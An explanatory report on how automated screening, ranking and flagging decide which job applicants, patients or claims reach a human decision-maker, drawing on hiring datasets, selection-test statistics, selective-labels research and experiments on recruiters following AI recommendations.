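# Upstream filtering in hiring and triage: how automated screening settles which cases a person gets to decide

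## What is upstream filtering, and what forms does it take?

Upstream filtering is the use of a screening, scoring or ranking step, now mostly done by software, to determine which cases reach a person for a decision, or in what order. Employers filter job applications this way, hospitals filter scans and referrals, and public authorities filter tax returns and benefit claims. A person still makes the final decision, but usually only on the cases the filter passes on.

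The company pymetrics ran such a filter for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, an average of about 2,400 per position. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already held the job from random profiles in its database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and a score below it meant "do not recommend".

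On average, 58.2% of applicants passed. For a typical position, that means about 1,400 people were recommended and 1,000 were not. No employer interviews 1,400 people, so more sorting follows. If a recruiter opens the forty files with the highest scores, interviews a dozen people and hires one, the recruiter has decided among only those forty. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how each employer used the scores, which some received as red, yellow and green marks and others in five tiers. They still treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, because at this volume a hiring manager is unlikely to look at those applicants again.

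The filter in this example is the model together with the rule for using its scores. The cut-off is the score or rank below which a case goes no further or, in practice, nobody looks at it. Here it is 0.5 for the model and fortieth place for the recruiter. The shortlist is the set of cases the filter passes on for human review, here 1,400 people. The choice set is the set of cases the decision-maker has in front of them, here forty. The shortlist and choice set often differ, and the choice set limits the decision.

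### Why organisations filter

The usual reason for upstream filtering is volume. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analysed 109 million applications on the recruiting platform Ashby. Employers there received 121 applications per hire in early 2021, 319 at the end of 2024 and 291 in early 2026. The average recruiter now makes 7.3 hires a quarter, which means roughly 2,100 applications, or 33 each working day. In 2021, 7 to 8% of applications led to an interview, compared with 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical roles now.

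Other platforms report similar averages. Royle's *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (2026) gives about 254 applications per job on Greenhouse, and HR Dive (2026) reports 257.6 per job in 2025 from the software firm Employ, up from 207.2 a year earlier. The typical vacancy gets far fewer. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post by Past the Bots, which sells résumé checks, cites a median of 69 applicants per filled role from the software firm Workday, up from 58. The platforms have different customers and count different things, but much of the gap probably comes from a few famous employers pulling up the averages. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Royle that companies in the headlines get tens of thousands of applications for a role, while similar but lesser-known firms may get very few. Goldman Sachs received applications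 from 360,000 people for 2,600 internships in 2025, according to a USA TODAY report carried by Money Talks News.

Some of these figures support the case for filtering more strongly than others. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each of 33 files a day would need less than three hours, which is a lot of time but possible. Five minutes on each of 2,400 applications for one position would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Applications also arrive in bursts. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) describes a Utah consultant who posted one remote job, had 400 applications after 12 hours and more than 1,200 within days, and was still narrowing them down three months later. Cheap automation adds to these bursts. Chait told Fortune (2026) that for about $20 a job seeker can buy a tool that applies to any number of jobs. Some employers limit applications instead of sorting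 them. OpenAI accepts at most five per person in six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*.

Having people read every application would not give a neutral result either. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, cite a well-known American experiment in which identical résumés drew 50% more callbacks under white-sounding names than under African-American ones. But in a Greenhouse survey reported by Axios (2026), only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates.

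Employers can filter candidates at several stages of hiring. In sourcing, recruiters look for people who may not have applied, and tools such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant now search profiles for them. Someone the search misses never learns that there was a selection. Longlisting then identifies a broad pool of suitable applicants, and shortlisting picks the few who go on to interviews or closer assessment. Tests and interviews follow, then the offer. Axios reports that an AI system has interviewed about 63% of US applicants. Zhao and Wei (2026) warn in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that the word "matching" hides the differences between finding candidates, checking them against stated requirements, predicting whether they will reply and recommending an interview. Each step has its own inputs and consequences of error, and a single "match score" can obscure these differences.

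### Four forms

The simplest form is the hard cut, in which a case that falls below a cut-off goes no further. Examples are the 0.5 threshold at pymetrics and an application form that rejects anyone without a required licence. A hard cut is at least easy to find, because someone chose the threshold and the organisation can count who fell below it.

A ranked list removes nobody. It puts the most promising cases at the top and relies on the reader to stop somewhere. Readers give more attention to high places regardless of who is in them, a tendency researchers call position bias. Fabris and colleagues note that recruiters read further down a list than ordinary web users do but still show this bias, particularly under time pressure. In their own experiment, people made some of their picks from the lower half, but the lists had only ten or twenty candidates. In a list of 2,400, the cut-off is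 wherever the reader gives up, which depends on their workload, so an applicant in 60th place may be read in a slack week but not in a busy one.

The reordered queue is common in medicine. Everyone gets seen, and the software changes only the order. Suppose a radiologist has sixty scans to read at ten minutes each. The last patient waits ten hours, and every scan that jumps ahead adds ten minutes to the wait of each patient it passes. This filter excludes people by delaying them, which may not harm a patient with a sprained wrist but may badly harm one with a bleed that the software missed. If new cases keep arriving faster than staff can clear them, staff never reach the bottom of the queue, and it becomes a ranked list.

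Flagging software lets most cases pass through untouched and picks out a few for attention, such as a tax return for audit, a patient for a specialist's review, or a student for a talk with an adviser. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines the early-warning scores that universities use to decide which students advisers should contact. An adviser working from the list of flagged students can spot someone who does not need help, but the list leaves out struggling students who the model predicts will succeed.

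Real systems mix these forms. An employer may turn away applicants who lack a licence, rank the others and flag a few for a fraud check, with a separate cut-off at each step.

### Benefits, burdens and the two kinds of error

Filters also differ in whether they select people for a benefit, such as an interview, a treatment or an adviser's time, or for a burden, such as an audit or a fraud investigation. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) calls the first kind "assistive" and the second "punitive". An assistive filter does harm when it wrongly leaves someone out, and a punitive filter does harm when it wrongly selects someone.

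Take an invented filter that handles 1,000 applicants, 100 of them suitable, and passes on 200.

| | Passed on | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable (100) | 70 correct | 30 false negatives |
| Unsuitable (900) | 130 false positives | 770 correct |

A false negative is a suitable case that the filter misses, and a false positive is an unsuitable case that it lets through. Recall is the share of all suitable cases that get through, here 70 out of 100, or 70%.

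Because this filter controls access to a benefit, the harm falls mainly on the 30. The 130 unsuitable applicants take up some of the recruiter's time, but the recruiter can read their files and discard them. Nobody at the later stage can reconsider the 30. Their number is also hard to learn outside an invented example, because an employer finds out how well people work only by hiring them.

The same table could describe a tax office's audit list, with 100 non-compliant taxpayers among 1,000. The 130 false positives are honest people who are audited unnecessarily. The 30 false negatives are non-compliant taxpayers who keep money they owe, which harms the public but not them. The error rate also depends on the denominator. Those 130 people are 14% of all honest taxpayers but 65% of everyone audited. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives a parallel from criminal justice, where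 the share of innocent people who are in jail differs from the share of people in jail who are innocent.

The same prediction can serve either purpose. Courts have used estimates of reoffending to deny bail or lengthen sentences, so people wrongly marked as high-risk suffer. *Case Study* (2020) describes a programme that used a similar prediction to offer social services to people likely to face another misdemeanour charge. There, a false positive wasted some staff effort, and the people at risk of harm were those the model missed.

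If a programme has 150 places and 10,000 people need one, recall cannot exceed 1.5%, however good the model is. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) makes this point about assistive programmes with tight resources, where even a very accurate model misses nearly everyone in need. Low recall therefore doesn't prove that a filter is bad. Fixed capacity also means that false positives in a benefit filter do some harm, because each one takes a place from a person in need. *Fairness Theatre* makes this point about advising slots.

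Studies also differ in what they label "positive". *Fairness Theatre* counts "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, so a struggling student whom the model overlooks is a false positive. In this report, "positive" means that the filter picks a case out, so the same student is a false negative. Comparing error rates across studies therefore requires first checking which result each study counts as positive.

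### What upstream filtering is not

In upstream filtering, software settles some cases alone and a person decides the rest, whereas under full automation no person decides any case. The difference is clear to the organisation, but for an applicant there may be none. HireVue, a company whose software interviews and assesses candidates, told USA TODAY that a human recruiter always makes the final decision. In the same report, Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers behind the pymetrics study, doubted that many recruiters look at applicants with low scores. Both may be right, because a person may have chosen everyone who got a job while no person considered most of those who did not. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated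 guidance on automation in recruitment*.

Automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points against it, is a different problem because it arises only when the person sees the case. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan but accepts the software's "normal" shows automation bias, whereas with upstream filtering the doctor may never get to the scan. The two can occur together, for instance when a recruiter reads only the top forty files and also trusts their scores. Training the recruiter to be more sceptical might help with those forty, but it would not help anyone ranked lower.

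### Power over the agenda

Political scientists worked on a similar problem long before screening software existed. In the 1950s Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way in city decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), which Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power* quotes and explains. They argued that power also works earlier, through the values, rules and procedures that keep some issues from coming up. A researcher who studies only votes will therefore miss the defeat of a group whose grievance never reaches the council.

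A recruiter's record of hires resembles that record of votes, but the motives can differ. Bachrach and Baratz had in mind people who gain from keeping an issue off the agenda, while a filter can shut someone out when nobody wanted that. At pymetrics, neither the vendor nor the employer had to think about any particular applicant. The vendor built the games and the model, and the employer influenced the result mainly by choosing which current employees the model used as its pattern.

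The longer a shortlist is, the less power its maker has. In *Shortlisting*, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) explain that if the list has as many names as there are winners, whoever drew it up has made the decision, and if it contains every candidate, there has been no shortlisting. In between, a longer list leaves the final choosers more freedom but gives them more to read. Their examples also show that a list of strong candidates can be a poor set to choose from. Four voters each have a different favourite among projects A, B, C and D, and all four rank E second. A shortlist of the four favourites leaves E out. If the vote then funds A and B, half the voters get nothing they wanted, though E would have pleased all of them.

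Economists use a related term, the consideration set, for the options a chooser actually weighs, as opposed to all that exist. Usually the chooser's limited attention determines this set, but in upstream filtering someone else's software largely determines it. Choices therefore reveal preferences only within the set. A manager who has never hired anyone over fifty may be prejudiced, or may never have been shown an applicant that old. *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020) models a drawback of widening the pool. In the model, a committee can at each step either look harder at a candidate it already has or search for a new one. Better search brings more minority candidates into consideration, but it can also leave less time for a second look at candidates who made a poor first impression.

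## How much of the outcome does the first stage settle?

Someone who chooses from a shortlist can turn down anyone on it but cannot pick anyone left off it, so the whole process cannot find a larger share of the suitable people than the filter does. How much harm this does, and to whom, depends mostly on how closely the filter's score tracks suitability and how long the shortlist is.

### The recall ceiling

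Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A filter passes on a shortlist of 100 that includes 60 of the suitable people, so its recall is 60%. A reviewer then reads the shortlist and recognises nine in ten of the suitable people on it. The process finds 54 of them:

end-to-end recall = filter's recall × reviewer's recall on the shortlist = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The filter screens out 40 of the 100 suitable people, and the reviewer rejects 6 of the remaining 60, so 54 get through. A perfect reviewer would raise that total to 60, a gain of 6. Raising the filter's recall from 60% to 80% and keeping the same reviewer would raise it to 72, a gain of 18.

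Improving one stage raises overall recall in proportion to the other stage's recall, so improving the weaker stage helps most. If the filter caught 95% of suitable people and the reviewer recognised only half of those, the employer would gain more by improving the reviewer's recall than the filter's.

The formula is true by definition, because the reviewer's recall counts only suitable people on the shortlist. The gain of 18 depends on the reviewer recognising the 20 newcomers as readily as the first 60. The filter scored these newcomers lower, perhaps because their files look unusual, and the reviewer may miss them for the same reason. If the reviewer recognised only half of them, the gain would be 10, still more than 6.

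Most hiring has more than two stages, and their recall rates multiply. Three stages with 80% recall each find 51% of the suitable people, and differences between groups compound in the same way. Most rejections usually happen at the earliest stage. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, examined nearly 800,000 applications to eight American technology companies. A typical posting drew 233 applicants. About 36 passed screening, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers, so screening accounted for about 85% of all rejections.

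### Accuracy and the length of the list

A recall of 60% is generous for so short a list. Psychologists who study hiring tests measure a test's accuracy by its correlation with later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the test puts everyone in the right order. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) gives tables that convert this correlation into the share of suitable people among those selected, assuming that scores and performance both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

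They gave the usual range of correlations as 0.20 to 0.50. If one applicant in ten is suitable and the filter shortlists the top 10%, a correlation of 0.50 makes 32% of the shortlist suitable. In the example, the filter finds 32 of the 100 suitable people. At 0.30 it finds 22, and a random list would include 10. To find 60, the filter would need a correlation of about 0.83.

The best applicant has better odds than someone who is just suitable, and the same model can be used to calculate how much better. If quality is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put the best of 1,000 people at about 3.24. With a correlation of 0.5, the filter's score is half the person's quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. The best applicant's expected score is therefore 1.62.

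A top-10% shortlist includes everyone who scores above 1.28. The best applicant misses it only if noise lowers their score by more than 0.34, which is 0.39 of the noise's standard deviation, so they make the list about 65% of the time. For a top-20% shortlist, the cutoff drops to 0.84 and the best applicant's chance of making it rises to about 82%.

The general formula is Φ((ρq − c) / √(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation, q is the person's quality, c is the cut-off and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. It gives these chances that the best of 1,000 reaches the shortlist:

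| Correlation | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 65% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 81% | 92% | 98% |

The calculation behind these figures uses 3.24 as the best person's quality in every pool. Letting that quality vary between pools changes the figures by a point or two at most.

Lengthening the list helps a weak filter far more than a strong one. Going from 10% to 20% adds 18 points at a correlation of 0.3 but only 6 at 0.7. The returns also shrink further down the list. In Taylor and Russell's tables, at a correlation of 0.5, the first hundred files contain 32 suitable people, the second about 20 and the third about 14. A random hundred would contain 10, so ranking adds little by the third hundred.

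A short list drawn from a large pool often misses the best applicant. If a recruiter reads the top forty of 2,400 files, as in the pymetrics illustration, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the best applicant is among the forty only about a third of the time. The chance is lower still when the shortlist has one name. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes simulations with about 190 candidates in which the correlation has to reach 0.92 before the top scorer is the best person half the time.

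### Why an organisation may hardly notice

Suppose the employer in the example has ten posts. The reviewer recognises 54 suitable people, enough to fill the posts five times over, so losing the 40 whom the filter screened out does the employer very little harm.

Even the weaker filter, with a correlation of 0.5, does the employer little harm. Suppose a perfect reviewer hires the ten best people on the top-10% shortlist. On the same bell-curve model, their average quality is about 2.4 standard deviations above that of the average applicant, compared with about 2.6 if the reviewer had read all 1,000 files. The reviewer reads only a tenth of the files, but the filter removes 68 of the 100 suitable people before anyone looks at them.

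Employers usually watch the share of hires who do well, which can rise even as recall (the share of suitable applicants who are hired) falls. Taylor and Russell wrote to defend tests that their colleagues thought too weak to bother with. In their main example, half of all employees are satisfactory and the test has a correlation of 0.50. If an employer hires the top-scoring 30% of applicants, 74% of them succeed, and if it hires the top 10%, 84% succeed. But out of 1,000 applicants, 500 of them suitable, the first employer hires 222 of the suitable people (44%) and the second hires 84 (17%).

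Requiring applicants to pass several tests widens the gap between the success rate of those who pass and the share of suitable applicants who do. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for such calculations, reworks a 1977 example with two strong tests, each with a correlation of 0.70 with performance. Of all applicants, 60% are suitable, and the employer sets the passing scores so that 20% pass both tests. Of those who pass, 97% succeed, but they include only 32% of the suitable applicants. The employer would have good reason to be pleased with its tests, and no reason to look further unless it tried out some of the people it rejected.

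In the main example, the filter removes 40 of the 100 suitable people who would otherwise compete for ten posts. Without the filter, each of the 100 would have a one in ten chance of a job. With it, the 40 have no chance and the other 60 each have a one in six chance. The number of jobs stays the same, so the filter moves opportunity from some suitable people to others. If its errors are random, someone who loses out at one employer may gain at the next. But if it marks a person down for a lasting feature of their record, and other employers use similar filters, that person's losses add up.

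### Triage has no spare candidates

A hospital cannot make up for a missed patient by treating someone else. If 100 of 1,000 scans show something urgent, a filter with the same 60% recall puts 60 urgent cases at the front of the queue and leaves 40 further back. The employer with ten posts would leave some unfilled only if recall fell below 10%, so that fewer than ten suitable people reached the shortlist. In the hospital, harm begins with the first miss, which may be grave if that patient is bleeding into the brain.

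Triage therefore needs a low cut-off, which produces many false alarms, and more of them when the filter is less accurate. In the bell-curve model, a filter with a correlation of 0.5 has to pass on about 70% of all cases to catch 95% of the urgent ones, which would save the radiologist little reading. With a correlation of 0.9, passing on about a quarter is enough. So a filter that works well for an employer can be nearly useless in a hospital, unless the patients it misses can safely wait.

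### When two imperfect judges beat one

In the examples so far, the filter only saves time and loses people. A filter can also improve the final choice, even when the reviewer has time to read everything. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, studied a model in which an algorithm passes on a few options from a larger set and a person picks one. Both have noisy estimates of the true order.

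Suppose there are three candidates, and A is better than B, who is better than C. The algorithm wrongly ranks them C, A, B and passes the top two to a person, whose own ranking, also wrong, is B, A, C. The algorithm alone would have chosen C, and the person alone would have chosen B. But because the algorithm has removed B, the person chooses A, the best candidate.

The opposite also happens, when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first but the person picks the runner-up. Donahue and colleagues proved that the helpful cases outweigh the harmful ones if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and make independent errors, and the algorithm passes on exactly two options. Their proof uses the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which an ordering is less likely the more pairs it has in the wrong order. The gain can be modest. With three candidates and the model's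 accuracy parameter set to 1, the person or the algorithm alone picks the best candidate about 67% of the time, and the two together about 69%.

The pair's advantage over the algorithm alone depends on their errors being independent. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and only adds noise to it, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone, whatever the length of the list. In the three-candidate case, the person's skill matters more than the algorithm's, because at this accuracy the algorithm already includes the best candidate in its top two about 91% of the time and has little room to improve. This fits the rule about working on the weaker stage, which here is the person's choice and in the hiring example was the filter. When the algorithm is clearly more accurate than the person, letting the person choose between its top two lowers the chance of getting the best candidate.

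Parasurama and Ipeirotis reached a similar conclusion for hiring, using bell-curve scores instead of rankings. They varied how much the filter and the manager agree while holding fixed how well each predicts true quality. Average hire quality was highest when the two sets of scores were uncorrelated and fell as agreement rose, because a filter that repeats the manager's judgement adds no information.

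The researchers estimated the average correlation between screening decisions and managers' decisions at 0.43, with higher values in finance and engineering and lower ones in legal and public relations jobs. They trained separate language models to predict each kind of decision from résumés and job descriptions, then compared the predictions. The estimate is rough because the model of managers' decisions was fairly weak and neither model could account for what a manager learns in an interview. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so their claim about quality rests on the mathematics.

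If this holds, it counts against the common practice of training filters on people's hiring decisions. LinkedIn trains its recommendations on recruiters' decisions because it cannot see how people perform once hired. Training on the manager's past choices raises the filter's agreement with the manager even further. Parasurama and Ipeirotis would rather train on job performance and penalise agreement with the manager. In their model, when the filter and the manager together have a fixed amount of information, the penalty eventually makes the filter somewhat less accurate, but the hires keep improving for a while after that point, so the most accurate filter does not produce quite the best hires.

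Personnel psychologists found the same interdependence between stages long before machine learning. *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996) simulated different ways of ordering and weighting tests and found that performance and minority hiring depended on both the screening and the selection stage, so the strategies could not be ranked simply. *Predicting adverse impact and multistage mean criterion performance in selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) replaced simulation with an analytical method that lets employers calculate the expected performance, cost and adverse impact of a sequence of tests before using it.

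### When a better ranking makes others worse off

Reviewers often have information that the filter lacks. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models an employer that sees a noisy ranking of candidates and also knows which of them already have jobs. The employer picks one person to interview and cannot go back and pick another. Candidates with jobs ("busy") are harder to hire, so the model divides their value to the employer by a penalty. But good candidates are more likely to be busy, because other firms have already hired them, so being busy is also evidence of quality.

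In the simplest version, one candidate is a star and the others are worth nothing to the employer. The best choice then depends on the penalty and on the odds ratio, which compares an ordinary candidate's odds of being free with the star's. If the odds ratio is larger than the penalty, the employer should favour busy candidates, and otherwise free ones. In one simulation, the star was free about 37% of the time and each of the others about 80%, for an odds ratio of about 6.5. The employer did best by looking for a busy candidate near the top of the list when the penalty was 1.5, and for a free one when it was 15.

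The more an employer trusts a ranking, the fewer candidates it should consider. A more accurate ranking therefore shortens the search, which can have unwelcome effects. For example, an employer may prefer candidates without jobs. As the ranking improves, the strongest candidate, who usually has a job, is more often in first place, and the employer becomes less willing to go down the list for someone unemployed. It ends up interviewing employed candidates more often and unemployed candidates less often.

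The employer always gains from the better ranking. Whether society loses depends on which effects one counts. Fewer interviews for unemployed people may lengthen unemployment, but an employed candidate can use a rival offer to get a raise. Employers that prefer busy candidates can end up picking one more or less often.

Improving the ranking can also make employers choose the top-ranked candidate less often. If an employer searches the same number of places in the ranking as before, a better ranking more often puts a strong candidate who already has a job first, and the employer skips them. A company that judged its ranking tool by clicks on the first result might conclude that the improvement had failed. These results come from a model in which candidates report honestly whether they have a job and the employer knows the odds and the penalty. They haven't been tested on field data, but they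 show that a filter's accuracy doesn't always predict its effect on the people it ranks.

### When a filter does no harm

A filter leaves the outcome unchanged if the reviewer would have rejected everyone it removed. Elkind and colleagues build their idea of "recovery" on this. A shortlist passes if the decision made from it has the qualities that a good decision from the full set would have. For an employer hiring one person, the shortlist only has to include the person the employer would have chosen from the whole pool. Removing applicants for a nursing post who aren't registered nurses easily meets this standard, as long as the software reads the registrations correctly.

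Screening can leave people with a grievance even when it doesn't change the outcome. In another of their examples, a city shortlists five of 20 projects and residents vote for one. Leaving out a project that half the residents support may not change the result if a more popular one would have won anyway. The excluded project's supporters will still feel shut out, and some may not vote next time.

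A filter that loses suitable people may still lose fewer than a reviewer who reads every file. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 100 shortlisted files works for a little over eight hours. Spreading that time over all 1,000 files would allow 30 seconds each. Reading everything is better only if a reviewer at that speed recognises more than 54% of the suitable people. An employer can measure this by giving reviewers files whose quality it already knows.

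## Can the person at the end correct the filter's mistakes?

A reviewer who sees only the shortlist cannot reinstate anyone the filter left out. Some reviewers can and do look beyond the shortlist, while others follow the software even on cases they can see for themselves.

### What the reviewer cannot see

In the earlier shortlist of 100 people, 60 were suitable. A careful reviewer will notice the 40 who weren't and may complain to the vendor. But the reviewer can't tell from the list whether the pool contained 60 suitable people, in which case the filter found them all, or 600, in which case it missed nine in ten.

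Waiting doesn't solve this, because an organisation learns how a case turns out only if it selects the case. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors gave this its usual name, the selective labels problem, in 2017. A label is the known outcome that a model learns from. In their central example, bail, the court finds out whether a defendant would miss the hearing or commit another offence only if the judge releases the defendant.

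The problem affects people as much as software. A recruiter with twenty years' experience has watched many hires succeed or fail but has rarely seen how a rejected applicant would have done. The recruiter may therefore hold a confident belief about a type of applicant without ever having tested it.

Medicine has a counterpart called verification bias. Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. Doctors then biopsy everyone with a positive result and a random tenth of those with a negative one. They find 60 cases in the first group and about 4 in the second, so the test seems to have caught 60 of 64 cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 94%. The true figure is 60%. The test also seems worse at clearing healthy people than it is. It correctly cleared 860 of the 900 healthy people, or 96%,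 but only 86 of the 126 who had a biopsy, or 68%.

Because the doctors picked the tenth of patients they checked at random, a statistician can count each of the 4 missed cases they found as ten, which gives the true total of 40. Real doctors are more likely to do a biopsy after a negative result when something else worries them. Those patients are more often ill than the rest, so counting each missed case as ten would overstate the total. If doctors never check anyone with a negative result, just as most employers never check the applicants they reject, this method can't estimate the number of misses.

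### Models that learn from their own choices

Retraining a model on new outcomes fixes only some of its mistakes. Suppose 20% of a firm's interviews lead to a hire, and the firm has interviewed ten people from an unfamiliar college whose graduates are as good as other candidates. There is about a 38% chance that the firm hires at most one of the ten. If that happens, the model puts the college's success rate at 10% or less, and a firm that interviews only the highest scorers stops inviting its graduates. The firm collects no more data on them, so every retraining produces the same low estimate.

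If four of the ten had happened to succeed instead, the firm would have invited more graduates of the college, and the estimate would have fallen towards 20%. The loop therefore tends to correct overestimates and preserve underestimates.

Some ways of training a model strengthen the feedback loop. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) describe two common shortcuts. One is to predict whom recruiters chose to interview, which teaches the model to copy their choices, good or bad. The other is to predict who gets hired but count everyone the firm never interviewed as a failure, even though the firm doesn't know whether it would have hired them. They cite research showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

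Systems that learn from clicks have a similar weakness. Zhao and Wei point out that clicks mix up exposure, preference and qualification. If no recruiter clicked on the candidate in 300th place, the candidate may have been unqualified or not to the recruiter's taste, but quite possibly the recruiter never scrolled that far. A model that treats the missing click as a rejection will rank similar candidates even lower.

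### Interviewing people to learn about them

One way out of the loop is exploration, which means selecting some cases partly for what the organisation will learn from them. Li and colleagues tested it on records of 88,666 applications, from January 2016 to April 2019, to a Fortune 500 company that hires for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

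The researchers trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017. Each model then chose as many interviewees from the later applications as the recruiters had, and learned from new outcomes after every 100 applicants. The first was a standard supervised model, which learns from past examples with known outcomes. It estimated each applicant's chance of getting the job if interviewed and picked those with the highest chances.

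The second model added an exploration bonus to the same estimate:

score = estimated chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty about that estimate

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose records differ from those in the training data, and it shrinks as outcomes for similar people accumulate. The factor of 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval. In effect, the model ranks people by how good they might plausibly be. If two applicants have the same estimate, the one with the larger uncertainty ranks higher.

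Black and Hispanic applicants, about 13% of the pool, fared very differently under the three methods.

| Who picks the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

If the company had switched to the supervised model, its interviews would have succeeded about three times as often, but the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees would have fallen by more than half. The interviewers could not have reversed that fall, because they would never have met the applicants the model screened out. The exploring model would have produced about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the supervised model, although by the end of the period the two models' estimated success rates were almost identical.

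Among people who got an interview, those whom recruiters were most likely to pick were no more likely to get the job than the others, and perhaps slightly less likely. In this case, recruiters were a weaker first-stage filter than either model.

The models' hire rates are estimates, since the company never interviewed many of the people the models picked. As in the correction for biopsies, Li and colleagues let each interviewed applicant stand in for similar people whom the recruiters had turned down, and gave more weight to the kinds of applicant recruiters rarely interviewed. This works only if recruiters weren't spotting something in the files that the data left out.

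The researchers could test that assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters granted interviews much more freely than others. If recruiters were good at spotting strong applicants, those chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those chosen by generous ones. They did no better. Another check was less conclusive. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a generous recruiter, 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model got the job, against 6.3% of those with low scores, a gap that chance could easily produce.

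Success in this study means being hired by the company, so any bias among its interviewers carries over into the measure. The selective labels problem is worse for job performance, because the researchers had ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. The researchers also replayed old records, so each model could learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five.

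The model increased diversity partly by using race, ethnicity and gender as signs of unfamiliarity. When the researchers removed these variables, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among the recruiters' interviewees.

### Following the recommendation

Reviewers may not judge independently even when they have every file in front of them. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to pick candidates for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-paying, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-paying, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers gave these four work histories that earlier readers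 had rated about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

In three of the four rounds, participants also saw which candidates an AI system recommended. The researchers simulated the system, so they could set how biased it was. Since participants had to choose three people from four good candidates, every sensible choice favoured one racial group by two to one. The researchers measured how often that group was white.

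For the well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates 49% of the time, whether they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. At the 90% rate, a white candidate got an interview about 95% of the time and an equally good non-white candidate about 55% of the time.

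When the simulated system's bias was milder, participants' choices were biased to almost the same degree. The researchers matched this milder bias to the results of tests on real language models. For the well-paid jobs, the system favoured white candidates in 74% of its recommendations, and participants favoured them in 75% of their choices.

Having a low opinion of the software did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for a well-paid job when the system recommended only non-white ones. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only about 4 points on average when the bias matched a familiar stereotype, but by 49 when it went against the stereotype, perhaps because they recognised only the kind of bias they expected.

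However, the design made it easy to follow the software. A person choosing among four equally good résumés loses nothing by taking a hint, and someone who sees only two biased rounds can hardly tell that the hints have a pattern. The experiment shows that people pass on a bias when they have no better information, but not that they would pick a worse candidate because the software recommended one. The participants were also not chosen for recruiting experience, and the researchers dropped about 15% of the rounds because someone had picked the unqualified candidate.

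An experiment that tested professionals on questions with known answers comes closer to that harder case. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave algorithmic recommendations to a random subset of the recruiters. According to Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and their judgements could be compared with true scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills.

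Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters have less incentive to check software as it becomes more accurate. If the software is wrong on one file in four and a recruiter spends five minutes checking each file, finding an error takes 20 minutes on average. If it is wrong on one file in twenty, finding an error takes 100 minutes. At some point a sensible recruiter stops checking. People could then get worse results with a very accurate system than with a less accurate one that keeps them alert.

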